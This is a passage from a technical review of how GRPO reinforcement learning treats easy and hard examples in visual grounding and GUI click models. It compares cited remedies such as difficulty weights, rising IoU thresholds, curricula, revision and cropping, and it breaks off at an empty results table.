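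Bay and Yearick also ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems whose starting success rates came from a real maths dataset. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each problem had its own parameter, though, so progress on easy problems could not affect the hard ones, whereas it can in a real network.

Zhou and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues in the GUI-G1 paper but reach a different conclusion. The GUI-G1 abstract says that training overfits easy examples because of biases in length and difficulty. The introduction says instead that the difficulty bias treats all samples equally, and the analysis section says that the division can shift the focus toward either harder or easier samples. Only the last claim is close to what Liu and colleagues found, and the formula itself does not imply a preference for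 easy examples. Training could still overfit easy examples, because real examples are not spread evenly around a success rate of 50%.

### Groups with nothing to compare

A group whose rollouts all hit or all miss teaches nothing under the hit reward. With eight rollouts, the probability of such a uniform group is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The next table combines this with the weights above. It gives the average update size, including the uniform groups, as a percentage of the size at a 50% success rate, assuming the same contrast between hits and misses at every success rate.

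| Success rate | Uniform groups (%) | Average update (%) | Without the division (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92 | 6 | 4 |
| 5% or 95% | 66 | 25 | 19 |
| 10% or 90% | 43 | 45 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |

These numbers are symmetric too, but the missing signal matters more for hard examples. If all eight rollouts hit a large button, the model has little left to learn from it, whereas if all eight miss an icon, the model still has everything to learn and the group provides no information about how. The model can quickly learn an example that it initially gets right 50% of the time, but progress on one that starts at 1% depends mostly on the model first improving through other examples.

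More rollouts would help, but hard examples need many of them. According to Bay and Yearick, getting 95% of the average update that a very large group would give takes 11 rollouts when the success rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

Hit rates on small targets are especially likely to stay near zero. Suppose a model's clicks scatter around the correct point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 pixels in each direction. The model would hit the cancel button from the earlier examples, which measures 100 by 40 pixels, 30% of the time, but a 16-by-16-pixel icon only 2.5% of the time. All eight rollouts would miss in about 6% of the button's groups and 82% of the icon's, even though the clicks scatter equally around both targets.

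An IoU reward with a threshold makes this worse. A predicted box of the right size gets the hit reward if its centre is anywhere inside the target, but to reach an IoU of 0.5, its centre must fall within a region a quarter as large. For the icon, a purely horizontal error can be at most 5 pixels, compared with 8 under the hit reward. With the same scatter as before, the button's success rate drops to about 9% and the icon's to 0.6%, so 95% of the icon's groups are uniform. In practice, errors in box size will lower both success rates further.

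Filtering the training data can remove hard examples that the model could have learned later in training. For the final GUI-G1 model, Zhou and colleagues had the base model try every training example eight times and discarded those it always or never got right. This saves computation, but an icon that the model hits 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being missed all eight times and discarded.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the share of uniform groups during training, separately for easy and hard examples, in plain GRPO and in a version that gives small targets more weight. The weighted version lagged on the easy examples at first and later overtook plain GRPO. On the hard examples it kept a lower share of uniform groups, which they interpret as better learning. This is plausible, but the curves combine groups in which every attempt hits with groups in which every attempt misses. A lower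 share could therefore mean that the model had mastered fewer hard examples, and plotting the two kinds of group separately would have shown whether it had.

### When the group gives a misleading signal

Even a group with both hits and misses can make a hard example look easier than it is. At a true success rate of 5%, a mixed group of eight usually has one hit, and that hit gets an advantage of +2.65 instead of the +4.36 that the true rate would give. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, when groups with all hits or all misses are excluded, hits on hard prompts get too little credit on average and misses on easy prompts get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix the problem for hits at the extremes of difficulty.

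They conclude that the model learns too little from hard questions and exploits easy ones too much. The first half of this conclusion follows more directly than the second. At a 95% success rate, the single miss gets −2.65 instead of −4.36, so training also corrects the remaining errors on the easy example too little. This mirrors the effect on the hard example, and the update is still the same size at a 5% success rate as at 95%.

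Uniform groups can also reinforce wrong answers when the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) notes that if all the answers are right or all are wrong, any remaining reward, such as one for format or length, determines the advantages. Suppose all eight clicks miss an icon and one response also breaks the required format. The seven well-formed misses then get an advantage of +0.38 each, and the update makes those wrong clicks more likely. When this happens on easy examples, it reinforces correct clicks.

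### Why plain IoU rewards favour solved examples

The symmetry between easy and hard examples depends on the reward being 0 or 1. With plain IoU as the reward, the scores in a group of good boxes almost always differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, so examples the model has essentially solved keep producing full-sized advantages. The same happens with a centre bonus for clicks. When none of the boxes in a group overlap the target, they all earn 0 and the example produces no advantages.

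In *UniVG-R1*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) used this reward with a format reward and eight rollouts per example. Their model finds objects across several images, such as the piece of furniture in one photograph that suits the objects in another. They called a training example easy if its rollouts had an average IoU above 0.7 and hard if the average was below 0.3. During training, the share of easy examples grew, and the shares of medium and hard examples shrank.

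Bai and colleagues argue that normalisation gives an example with an average IoU of 0.8 the same size of update as one with 0.2, so that late in training most updates come from easy examples. In one sense this is right, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every non-uniform group a mean square of 1. However, the share of easy examples also grows when training succeeds, since hard examples become easy as the model learns them. The curve shows easy examples becoming more common, but this doesn't establish that they prevented the model from learning the rest. Giving hard examples more weight did raise the model's scores, which is better evidence that they had been getting too little.

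Another of their comparisons suggests that GRPO works less well on tasks where the model rarely succeeds at first. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 21,000 examples, once with reinforcement learning alone and once with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and tested both versions on ten kinds of multi-image task. On the four tasks where the untrained model scored below 17%, the reinforcement learning version scored an average of 14 points lower than the supervised one. On the other six, it averaged only 2.4 points lower, with individual results ranging from 12 points lower to 11 higher. The comparison somewhat favors the supervised version, because it also learned from explanations written by a larger model.

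When GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it helped the weaker model much more. The average score rose from 41.1% to 56.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 69.0% to 70.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had not fully developed its reasoning in the supervised stage. It may also have had more examples of medium difficulty, where its rollouts differed most.

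### Why wrong answers grow longer

The original GRPO formula also divides by the length of the response. The algorithm applies a response's advantage to each of its tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time, and then averages over the tokens. For a hit with an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 1/40, or 0.025, in a 40-token response, but only 0.008 in a 120-token one. For a miss with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.025 and −0.008.

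Short correct answers therefore get more reinforcement per token than long ones, and long wrong answers get less punishment per token than short ones. Over time, this pushes correct answers to get shorter and wrong answers to get longer.

Liu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward grew more slowly. When they removed both divisions, length grew much less, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. They removed both at once, but only the division by length gives long and short responses different weights per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) suggests that wrong answers are an important source of the growth, because a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained only on right ones.

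Longer wrong answers do not necessarily mean lower accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct samples with training on only incorrect ones, and correcting the length bias did not change the performance trends.

In GUI-G1, Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers became longer during training and correct ones shorter. This matches the prediction, but wrong answers also come increasingly from hard targets as the model masters the easy ones, and hard targets may lead it to write more in any case. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is stronger evidence because it shows what happens when the suspected cause is removed.

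Zhou and colleagues consider the length bias a form of difficulty bias, since it makes wrong answers longer and therefore hard examples harder to learn from. This argument holds only if the extra text makes the model's answers worse, as they found for grounding. It also requires responses that vary in length, and a model that writes only four coordinates can't make its wrong answers much longer. GUI-G1-3B, which outputs a box without reasoning first, uses 37 to 39 tokens on average on ScreenSpot, compared with 107 to 114 for InfiGUI-R1, which reasons before it answers.

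### Why the model stays uncertain about coordinates

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, found that a model trained on grounding stays uncertain of what to write, whereas training on maths problems usually makes a model more certain. They compared the entropy of two models that started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one trained on reasoning tasks and the other on grounding with an IoU reward. Entropy is high when a model gives many possible next tokens similar probabilities and low when it strongly prefers one. It fell sharply in the reasoning model but stayed high in the grounding model, especially for coordinates and for the names of objects in its reasoning.

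Their explanation is that a maths problem often has a single correct answer, while dozens or even hundreds of slightly different boxes have nearly the same IoU. Inexact annotations make it even harder to tell which box is better. The model spreads its probability over all these boxes, so each one is unlikely, even if it has a high advantage. Reinforcing an unlikely response tends to raise entropy, whereas reinforcing a likely one lowers it. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that responses with positive advantages had low probabilities during training.

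High entropy does not always mean that the model is unsure where the object is. Writing 412 instead of 413 for a coordinate hardly moves a box, but the two count as different responses. This scatter could matter more for small targets. A ten-pixel shift has little effect on the IoU of a large object, so training does little to remove it, but the same shift can make a box miss a tiny icon altogether. Scatter also increases the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds when the model's preferred answer is slightly off. Li and colleagues did not compare large and small targets, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

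### Little improvement after supervised training

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, November 2026) shows how little GRPO can add when a model is already well trained. Its models learned to find a structure or change in a series of medical images, first through supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples with written explanations, and then through GRPO with IoU and format rewards on a separate set of 32,000 examples.

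For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the mean IoU on 9,630 test questions by 0.37 points, to 75.32. In three runs with different random seeds, tested on a smaller development set, the average gain was only 0.06 points. Scores on some individual tasks changed much more. Tracking an object across images improved by 3.1 points, but concept grounding, which requires the model to recognise the same kind of structure in very different images, fell by 4.55 points. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 0.30 points overall and did not have this loss in concept grounding.

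Dukre and colleagues then sampled eight answers to each of 128 training prompts from the four hardest tasks, counting an answer as a success if its IoU was at least 0.5. All eight answers failed on 20 prompts, but at least one succeeded on the other 108, so most groups contained a good box that GRPO could have reinforced. However, the model already averaged about 80% success on those 108 prompts, which limited what it could gain from them.

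Uniform failures can explain why the 20 remaining prompts were hard to learn, but not why the model did not improve more on the others. Dukre and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including too little contrast within groups on the hardest examples and a reward that measures overlap but not whether the model recognised the right finding. They have not yet tested these explanations.

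## Remedies that shift training toward hard examples

Examples that the model almost always misses contribute little to training, mainly because most of their groups contain no hit. Some researchers give these examples more weight, which can help only when a group contains a hit. Others select examples by success rate, make the reward stricter as the model improves, or change how they sample so that fewer groups fail completely.

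### Weights based on target size

Zhou and colleagues treat small targets as hard ones. For GUI-G1, they multiply each example's update by a weight that depends on $\lambda$, the relative size of the target box (its width plus height, divided by the image's width plus height):

$$w = 0.5 + \frac{1/\lambda - \min(1/\lambda)}{\max(1/\lambda) - \min(1/\lambda)}$$

The minimum and maximum run over the whole training set, so the largest target gets a weight of 0.5 and the smallest gets 1.5. Suppose the targets range from 0.01 to 0.5 and the screen measures 1280 by 720 pixels:

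| Target | Relative size | Inverse | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 pixels | 0.01 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 0.016 | 62.5 | 1.12 |
| 70 by 30 pixels | 0.05 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Cancel button, 100 by 40 pixels | 0.07 | 14.3 | 0.63 |
| 150 by 50 pixels | 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 700 by 300 pixels | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |

Only the tiniest targets gain much. The cancel button is far smaller than the 700-pixel panel, but its weight is only 0.13 higher.

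The weights also depend heavily on the smallest box in the data. If one faulty annotation marked a box of 2 by 2 pixels, the weight of the 10-pixel target would drop from 1.50 to 0.70, and almost every other target would have a weight close to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the weights on ScreenSpot with the same 900-example training set-up as their reward experiments. They also tested GRPO without length normalisation, the division by response length that makes wrong answers grow longer.

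| Training | Mobile icons (%) | Desktop icons (%) | Web icons (%) | All targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 82.4 | 60.7 | 68.4 | 82.3 |
| Without length normalisation | 81.9 | 65.7 | 71.9 | 83.2 |
| With size weights | 79.6 | 62.8 | 73.8 | 83.3 |

Icons were harder than text on all three platforms, so they should have benefited most from a method that favours hard targets. The average of the three icon scores rose from 70.5% to 72.1% with the size weights, but it rose to 73.2% when length normalisation was removed, a change unrelated to target size. With the size weights, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on mobile icons and from 87.6% to 85.5% on desktop text. The overall gain of one point is about 13 of the 1,272 test items, which is less than a change of random seed can produce.

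The mobile averages in the published table are also wrong. They are between 97.8% and 98.2%, higher than both the text and icon scores they are supposed to average. Weighting the separate scores by the number of targets of each kind gives overall averages within 0.3 points of the published ones, so the error doesn't seem to affect the comparison.

### Weights based on the model's own rewards

Target size is a convenient measure of difficulty because it is known before training, but the two don't always match. A form may have two large "Continue" buttons, only one of which continues the right task. Although both are easy to hit, the model may choose the wrong one most of the time. GUI-G1's formula would give this example almost the lowest weight. Conversely, a tiny "×" in the corner of a window may be easy to find because nearly every program puts it there.

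For UniVG-R1, Bai and colleagues instead measure difficulty by the average IoU $m$ of the eight rollouts in the current group. An example's weight therefore falls as the model learns it. They tried three formulas and tested them on MIG-Bench, a collection of ten multi-image grounding tasks:

| Weight | At average IoU 0.2 | At average IoU 0.8 | Ratio | MIG-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70.65 |
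| $-\log m$ | 1.61 | 0.22 | 7.2 | 71.57 |
| $(1-m)^2$ | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 71.56 |
| $e^{1-m}$ | 2.23 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 72.64 |

All three weighting formulas helped, and the mildest helped most. It gives an example with an average IoU of 0.8 more than half the weight of one with an average of 0.2, while the squared formula nearly removes the easier example from training.

The gentlest formula helped mostly on hard tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points on the four tasks where plain GRPO scored lowest, compared with 0.6 points on the other six. But nearly two thirds of the total gain came from two tasks whose test sets, judging by the accuracy percentages, had only 94 and 97 questions. The gain on these two tasks amounts to 12 more correct answers in total. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.4 points, and accuracy on one of the two tasks fell by about three points.

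Reward-based weighting treats wrong annotations as hard examples. If the target box covers the wrong object, or only part of the right one, good answers keep earning a low IoU, so the example keeps its high weight. Size-based weighting avoids this problem unless the faulty box is also very small.

### Difficulty scores and zooming in GUI-C²

For GUI-C², Li and colleagues combine both kinds of measure. Before training, the base model clicks eight times on each example. Its success rate counts most toward the difficulty score, which also includes the target's size, the average distance of the clicks from the target, how widely they scatter, and how often the program cannot read the answer. Li and colleagues then rank the examples within each platform. With $q$ for an example's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the weight is

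$$\alpha = 1 + \lambda_d\,(q - 0.5)$$

within fixed upper and lower limits. Here $\lambda_d$ sets the strength of the weighting. At a strength of 1, weights would run evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, with the median example at 1. Because only the order matters, a single extreme example can't compress all the other weights as it can in GUI-G1. However, the scores come from the untrained model and don't change as it learns.

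GUI-C²'s difficulty weights raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 43.7% to 46.4% with the same training examples, the clearest result for such weights on a hard screenshot test. Part of the gain may come from undoing a side effect of GUI-C²'s training formula, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation and so makes the updates from rarely solved examples relatively smaller.

Zooming in on small targets contributed more. Even limiting the system to a single crop lowered accuracy to 41.4%. Zooming also increases the time per click from 1.50 to 3.05 seconds.

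To make sure that zooming improves the click, Li and colleagues reward each later stage as follows:

$$\tilde{R}_t = S_t + \beta^+ \max(S_t - S_{\text{best}},\, 0) - \beta^- \max(S_{\text{best}} - S_t,\, 0)$$

$S_t$ is the click's score at stage $t$, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best score from the stages before it. The bonus for improvement applies only to the text that the model writes at the later stage, so a poor first click earns no extra reward for leaving room to improve.

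### Filtering by success rate

Filtering determines which examples enter training. GUI-C² uses the same filter as GUI-G1, discarding examples that the base model gets right in all or none of its eight attempts. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) favors harder examples, keeping only those with a success rate between 0% and 75%. The stated aim is to avoid groups without a training signal, so the range presumably excludes 0%.

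The outcome of eight attempts is partly luck. The next table gives the chance that an example survives each filter, assuming that the attempts are independent:

| True success rate | At least one hit and one miss (%) | One to six hits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 34 | 34 |
| 50% | 99 | 96 |
| 95% | 34 | 6 |
| 99% | 8 | 0.3 |

The 75% limit removes most of the nearly solved examples, so the remaining data is harder on average. But it doesn't bring back any of the hardest examples, and both filters discard 92% of those with a 1% success rate. If *POINTS-GUI-G* does keep examples with no hits, they remain available in case the model learns to solve them later.

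Filtering also limits how far the weights can shift training toward hard examples. GUI-G1 removes the icons that the base model missed in all eight attempts, so the highest weight goes to the smallest target it hit at least once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter ignores the value of examples with eight failures and that using them might improve accuracy further.

Filtering mostly saves computation. GUI-C² used 4,624 examples to train its 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 17,000 for GUI-G1, and scored higher on ScreenSpot-Pro. However, the two systems differ in much more than their data, and neither group's ablations include a run on unfiltered examples. Repeating the filter with a partly trained model could recover some of the discarded examples, but it would require eight more attempts on each.

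### A threshold that rises with performance

A strict IoU threshold gives a weak model almost no rewards, while a loose one rewards oversized boxes. *MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a loose threshold and tightens it when the model is ready. The model locates skin lesions, heel bones in X-rays and thyroid nodules in ultrasound images.

A box earns a reward of 1 if its IoU reaches the current threshold, which starts at 0.3. The program looks at the last 30 training steps and raises the threshold only when three conditions hold:

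- The average reward is high enough.
- The reward does not vary too much from step to step.
- The average IoU is at least 0.10 above the threshold.

With the main settings, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.80. In the last stage, a box that contains the whole target can have at most 1.25 times the target's area to meet the threshold.

Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each method. The table gives the average percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, followed by the percentage with at least 0.8:

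| Training | Skin lesions | Heel bones | Thyroid nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.3 / 74.2 | 92.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 28.7 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 64.7 / 18.6 | 66.8 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 10.9 |
| Thresholds that rise at preset times | 88.9 / 64.4 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 15.6 |
| Plain IoU | 92.9 / 69.3 | 74.2 / 11.5 | 57.2 / 21.9 |
| MedLoc-R1 | 94.5 / 76.0 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 66.2 / 29.6 |

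The rising threshold beat the fixed one by 23 to 30 points at the 0.5 level, far more than random variation could explain. It beat supervised fine-tuning by only two to four points at that level and one to two points at the 0.8 level, where results typically varied by more than that between seeds. So raising the threshold mostly fixed a form of reinforcement learning that had been doing much worse than supervised fine-tuning.

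On the ultrasound images, the threshold probably never reached 0.70, because moving up from 0.60 requires an average IoU of at least 0.70 and the finished model's test results imply an average of at most 0.69. A schedule based only on elapsed time would have tightened the reward anyway.

The method has many settings, and bad choices can lower its scores. On skin lesions, three versions with fixed pacing scored between 71.5% and 87.9% at the 0.5 level, all below plain IoU, which has no threshold to tune. Versions that shrank the steps by a simple formula did better, at 92.5% and 94.0%.

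The threshold is also the same for every example, and it rises when the model does well on average. Suppose the model's best box for a faint nodule has an IoU of 0.35. That box earns a reward at the start of training but stops earning one once the threshold moves to 0.45. The schedule therefore helps hard examples early in training but can stop helping them later. Bai and colleagues' weights adjust to each example separately, but they multiply an update that may be zero.

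### Ordering examples by reasoning length

In *Start Small, Think Big*, Yan, Chen and Zou (2026) change the order of the training examples rather than their weights. Their method, CuRPO, has the base model write eight answers with reasoning for each example, then sorts the examples by average reasoning length, shortest first. Within each 50-token band, examples with higher rewards come first. They assume that a model writes more when a target is harder to find.

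Reasoning length and reward had a correlation of −0.44. Longer reasoning tends to go with worse bounding boxes, but length explains only about a fifth of the variation in reward, so ranking examples by length will put many of them in the wrong order.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with the examples in different orders and compared it with Visual-RFT, an earlier GRPO method. The scores are mean average precision:

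| Test set | Visual-RFT | Random order | By length | By reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 21.28 | 33.09 | 33.80 | 32.64 |
| RefCOCO, test | 20.38 | 29.92 | 31.42 | 27.89 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 18.41 | 26.82 | 26.18 | 26.85 |
| RefCOCO+, test | 20.90 | 24.34 | 25.10 | 23.55 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 23.39 | 27.98 | 29.27 | 32.65 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise a gain of 12.52 points on RefCOCO with ordering by length, but random ordering gained 11.81. Across the five test sets, ordering by length improved on Visual-RFT by an average of 8.3 points and random ordering by 7.6, so ordering by length added about 0.7 points.

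Most of the improvement must have come from something else. One candidate is the reward, which uses generalised IoU:

$$\text{gIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{C - U}{C}$$

$C$ is the area of the smallest box that encloses both the predicted box and the target, and $U$ is the area they cover together. If two predictions both miss the target, the one that leaves less empty space in the enclosing box gets the higher score. A group in which no box touches the target can therefore still produce a training signal, but like the distance rewards for clicks, this score risks rewarding a nearby wrong object.

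Another possible remedy is to leave out the written reasoning. On LISA, Yan and colleagues report an average IoU of up to 39.6 for a model trained to answer directly and 38.7 for their best ordered run. They also write that ordering by length beat training without reasoning at every data size, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Ordering examples by reward gave a clear improvement only on RefCOCOg, where the expressions are longer. The order used is unclear because the text describes going from easy to hard, but the published algorithm sorts the scores in ascending order, which would put the examples with the lowest rewards first.

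### Revising a failed answer

When every rollout fails, one option is to show the model a failed answer and ask it to try again. *From Failure to Feedback* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) builds this into training with a method called group revision. The model first writes one answer to an example, giving a box and a point for each object. A follow-up prompt then shows it that answer and asks for a revision. The model writes eight revisions, which GRPO compares with one another. At test time, the model answers once, without revising.

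In one of their examples, the best of eight ordinary answers had an IoU of 0.15, and the best of eight revisions had 0.75. They also plotted the best IoU in each group for hard training examples where ordinary sampling had earned no reward. Revised answers earned a reward on many of these, and most of the examples that improved passed the usual threshold of 0.5.

The reward for a revision includes a bonus for improving on the first answer. The program calculates a cost $\Phi$ for each answer from its IoU and from the distances between predicted and correct coordinates, with 0 for a perfect match. The bonus is

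$$5 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Phi_{\text{first}} - \Phi_{\text{revised}}}{\Phi_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

If the first answer has a cost of 0.5, a revision with a cost of 0.45 earns a bonus of 0.5, and one with a cost of 0.2 earns 3.0. A revision with a cost of 0.6 earns no bonus. The bonus can distinguish better revisions from worse ones even if none passes the threshold.

Since all eight revisions share the same first answer, $\Phi_{\text{first}}$ is constant within the group. The bonus therefore ranks the revisions by closeness to the target and acts as a graded reward, apart from the cut-off at zero. The first answer is not part of the group that GRPO reinforces, so the model gets no direct reward for making it worse. Liu and colleagues add that most revisions improved only slightly on their first answers, which they take as a sign that the model had not learned to give poor first answers.

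The method also multiplies each advantage by 1 plus the relative improvement. This reinforces the best revisions more strongly, but it applies to negative advantages too, so it can increase the penalty on a revision that improves on the first answer by less than the others do.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with separate training runs for single objects and for counting, were:

| Training | ReasonSeg test, outline overlap | RefCOCOg test, boxes (%) | PixMo-Count test, correct counts (%) |
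|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 58.67 | 86.67 | 70.53 |
| With revised answers | 60.24 | 87.03 | 71.94 |
| With the improvement bonus and scaling as well | 61.11 | 87.97 | 72.97 |

Revision and the bonus each helped on all three tests. But no run in the comparison adds the same graded bonus to ordinary answers, so some of the gain in the last row might be possible without revision. The method also needs an extra answer for each example, which the model has to process again before every revision.

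### Showing the same target in different crops

In *VISTA*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when all eight rollouts used the same screenshot, fewer than 5% of groups contained both hits and misses. They instead gave each rollout a different random crop, normally 90% of the screenshot's width and height and always containing the whole target, and recalculated the target box to match. The share of groups with both hits and misses rose to about 20%.

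A crop this large barely magnifies the target, but it shifts the coordinates that the model has to write, so the model may hit a target in one view and miss it in another. Crops can therefore also reveal mistakes on easy targets that the model always hits in the full screenshot.

Using different views also made the answer format less stable, so Qiu and colleagues added the correct answer as a ninth response, called the anchor. The anchor is the centre of the target box, preferably in a crop where the model missed. It gets the same advantage as a hit, but only if the model hit the target in at least one of the eight views, so it counts most when hits are rare.

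Groups with eight misses still produce no update. Turning the anchor on for them lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 64.3% to 57.8%. The standard deviation of eight zeros is zero, and dividing by the tiny constant that replaces it gave the anchor a very large advantage. A supervised loss with a constant weight avoids this problem, but it scored 63.9%, slightly below training without an anchor.

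For Qwen3-VL-8B, the separate parts had these effects:

| Training | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.2 | 63.4 |
| GRPO with cropped images as extra data | 95.1 | 64.0 |
| GRPO with eight crops per group | 95.4 | 64.3 |
| GRPO with the anchor | 95.3 | 64.8 |
| Both, as in VISTA | 95.5 | 65.8 |

Comparing crops within a group scored only 0.3 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than using cropped images as ordinary training data, a small gain for four times as many useful groups. The full method gained 2.4 points over GRPO but took about 25% more training time. With three newer Qwen3.5 models, it gained between 0.9 and 2.0 points. The increase reported in the abstract, from 52.7% to 65.8%, is much larger because it is measured from the model before any of this training, and most of it came from ordinary GRPO.

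### Gains on hard examples

The next table compares each remedy with the closest alternative that leaves it out. The tests use different units, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Compared with | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size weights, GUI-G1 | GRPO | ScreenSpot | 1.0 |
| Reward-based weights, UniVG-R1 | GRPO | MIG-Bench | 2.0 |
| Difficulty weights, GUI-C² | Same data, equal weights | ScreenSpot-Pro | 2.7 |
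| Rising threshold, MedLoc-R1 | Plain IoU reward | Three medical sets, IoU of at least 0.5 | 1.6, 20.0 and 9.0 |
| Order by reasoning length, CuRPO | Random order | Five RefCOCO test sets | 0.7 on average |
| Group revision | GRPO | ReasonSeg | 2.4 |
| Crops and anchor, VISTA | GRPO | ScreenSpot-Pro | 2.4 |

Apart from MedLoc-R1, the gains are under three points, and several are no larger than the differences that a new random seed can cause.

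Almost all of these numbers are averages over whole test sets. ScreenSpot-Pro is hard overall, but it includes targets that the models already find reliably, and neither Li and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues split the gain from their training method by target size. Liu and colleagues examined hard examples separately only during training, and they measured recovered rewards, not the finished model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also measured how often the model hit the target in all of several views, which rose from 87.6% with GRPO to 92.4%, but they measured this on 250 training examples. The breakdown of MIG-Bench by task comes closest to a test on hard cases, and the icon breakdown in GUI-G1 is weaker evidence in the same direction.

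A larger gain on a harder test doesn't prove that a remedy favours hard examples, because a harder test has more errors to correct. VISTA gained 2.4 points over GRPO on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.3 on ScreenSpot-v2. But GRPO had missed 36.6% of the targets on the first test and 4.8% on the second, so VISTA removed between 6% and 7% of the remaining errors on both.

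## Preference for large regions and trouble with small targets on large screens

Difficulty weights and filters address hard examples that training may neglect, such as small targets. But a target can also be hard because too much of its detail was lost before the image reached the model, and a reward computed from the final click cannot restore that detail.

### One icon at several resolutions

A 20 by 20 pixel icon covers nine times as large a share of a 1280 by 720 screen as it does of a 4K screen (3840 by 2160). Whether a model can recognise the icon on either screen, however, depends on how many pixels the icon still has in the copy of the screenshot that the model processes.

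That copy is often smaller than the original. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HART*, point out that popular vision-language models limit the number of pixels in an image, because large images need so much computation. Qwen2.5-VL turns an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels into 2,678 visual tokens, the units in which the language part of the model receives the picture, according to Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptVision*. That is about one token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels. At this rate, the icon would appear in different views as follows:

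| View | Icon's share of the view (%) | Icon's width in the view (pixels) | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K screen, full size | 0.005 | 20 | 10,580 |
| 4K screen, half the width and height | 0.005 | 10 | 2,645 |
| 4K screen, a third of the width and height | 0.005 | 6.7 | 1,176 |
| 1280 by 720 screen, full size | 0.043 | 20 | 1,176 |
| 1280 by 720 crop from the 4K screen | 0.043 | 20 | 1,176 |
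| The same crop, enlarged to twice the width and height | 0.043 | 40 | 4,702 |

At half its original width and height, the icon keeps only 100 pixels, a quarter of the original number, and fills about an eighth of one token's square. Thin lines blur into the background. If the bold and italic buttons on a toolbar then look the same, the model can only guess between them, and the hit reward reinforces whichever guess was correct. The model may therefore learn the button's usual position instead of its appearance.

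Shrinking the screenshot also makes clicks less accurate. An error of 6 pixels in the half-size view becomes 12 pixels on the real screen, which is enough to miss the icon even if the model was aiming at its exact centre. In the full-size view, the same 6-pixel error would still land on the icon.

Cropping restores a 20-pixel icon to its original resolution and makes it a larger part of the image. Upscaling the crop adds tokens but no new detail. Any of these changes could explain why a system improves with cropping.

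### How far the gap has closed

In 2025, GUI-G1-3B did far worse on ScreenSpot-Pro than on ScreenSpot. Within ScreenSpot-Pro, it found 49.5% of the text targets but only 16.8% of the icons. Icons are usually smaller than text labels, but they also contain no words for the model to match with the instruction, so size explains only part of the difference.

The next table compares GUI-G1-3B with three newer models, including InnerZoom-4B from *One Forward Beats Two* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The easier test is ScreenSpot for GUI-G1-3B and ScreenSpot-v2 for the others.

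| Model | Easier test (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Gap in points | Errors on ScreenSpot-Pro per error on the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-G1-3B (2025) | 90.3 | 37.1 | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| InnerZoom-4B (June 2026) | 95.2 | 66.2 | 29.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (late 2026) | 91.8 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 4.2 |
| GroundAnything (late 2026) | 95.6 | 76.0 | 19.6 | 5.5 |

The accuracy gap between ordinary and professional screens has shrunk by roughly half or more. But these models' error rates are still four to seven times as high on professional screens, because their errors on ordinary screens have fallen too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has narrowed the gap much further. It scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so its gap would be only 7.3 points even if it scored 100% on ordinary screens. These are overall scores, so they do not show whether the models now locate icons as accurately as text.

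### Training bias or perception?

If small targets are hard to locate mainly because they appear too small in the image, zooming in should help a model without further training. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B with a program that crops the region the model first points to, enlarges it and runs the model again on the enlarged crop. They also trained the model, first with supervised fine-tuning on 283,000 examples and then with GRPO and the hit reward on 100,000.

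| Qwen3-VL-4B | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | UI-Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|
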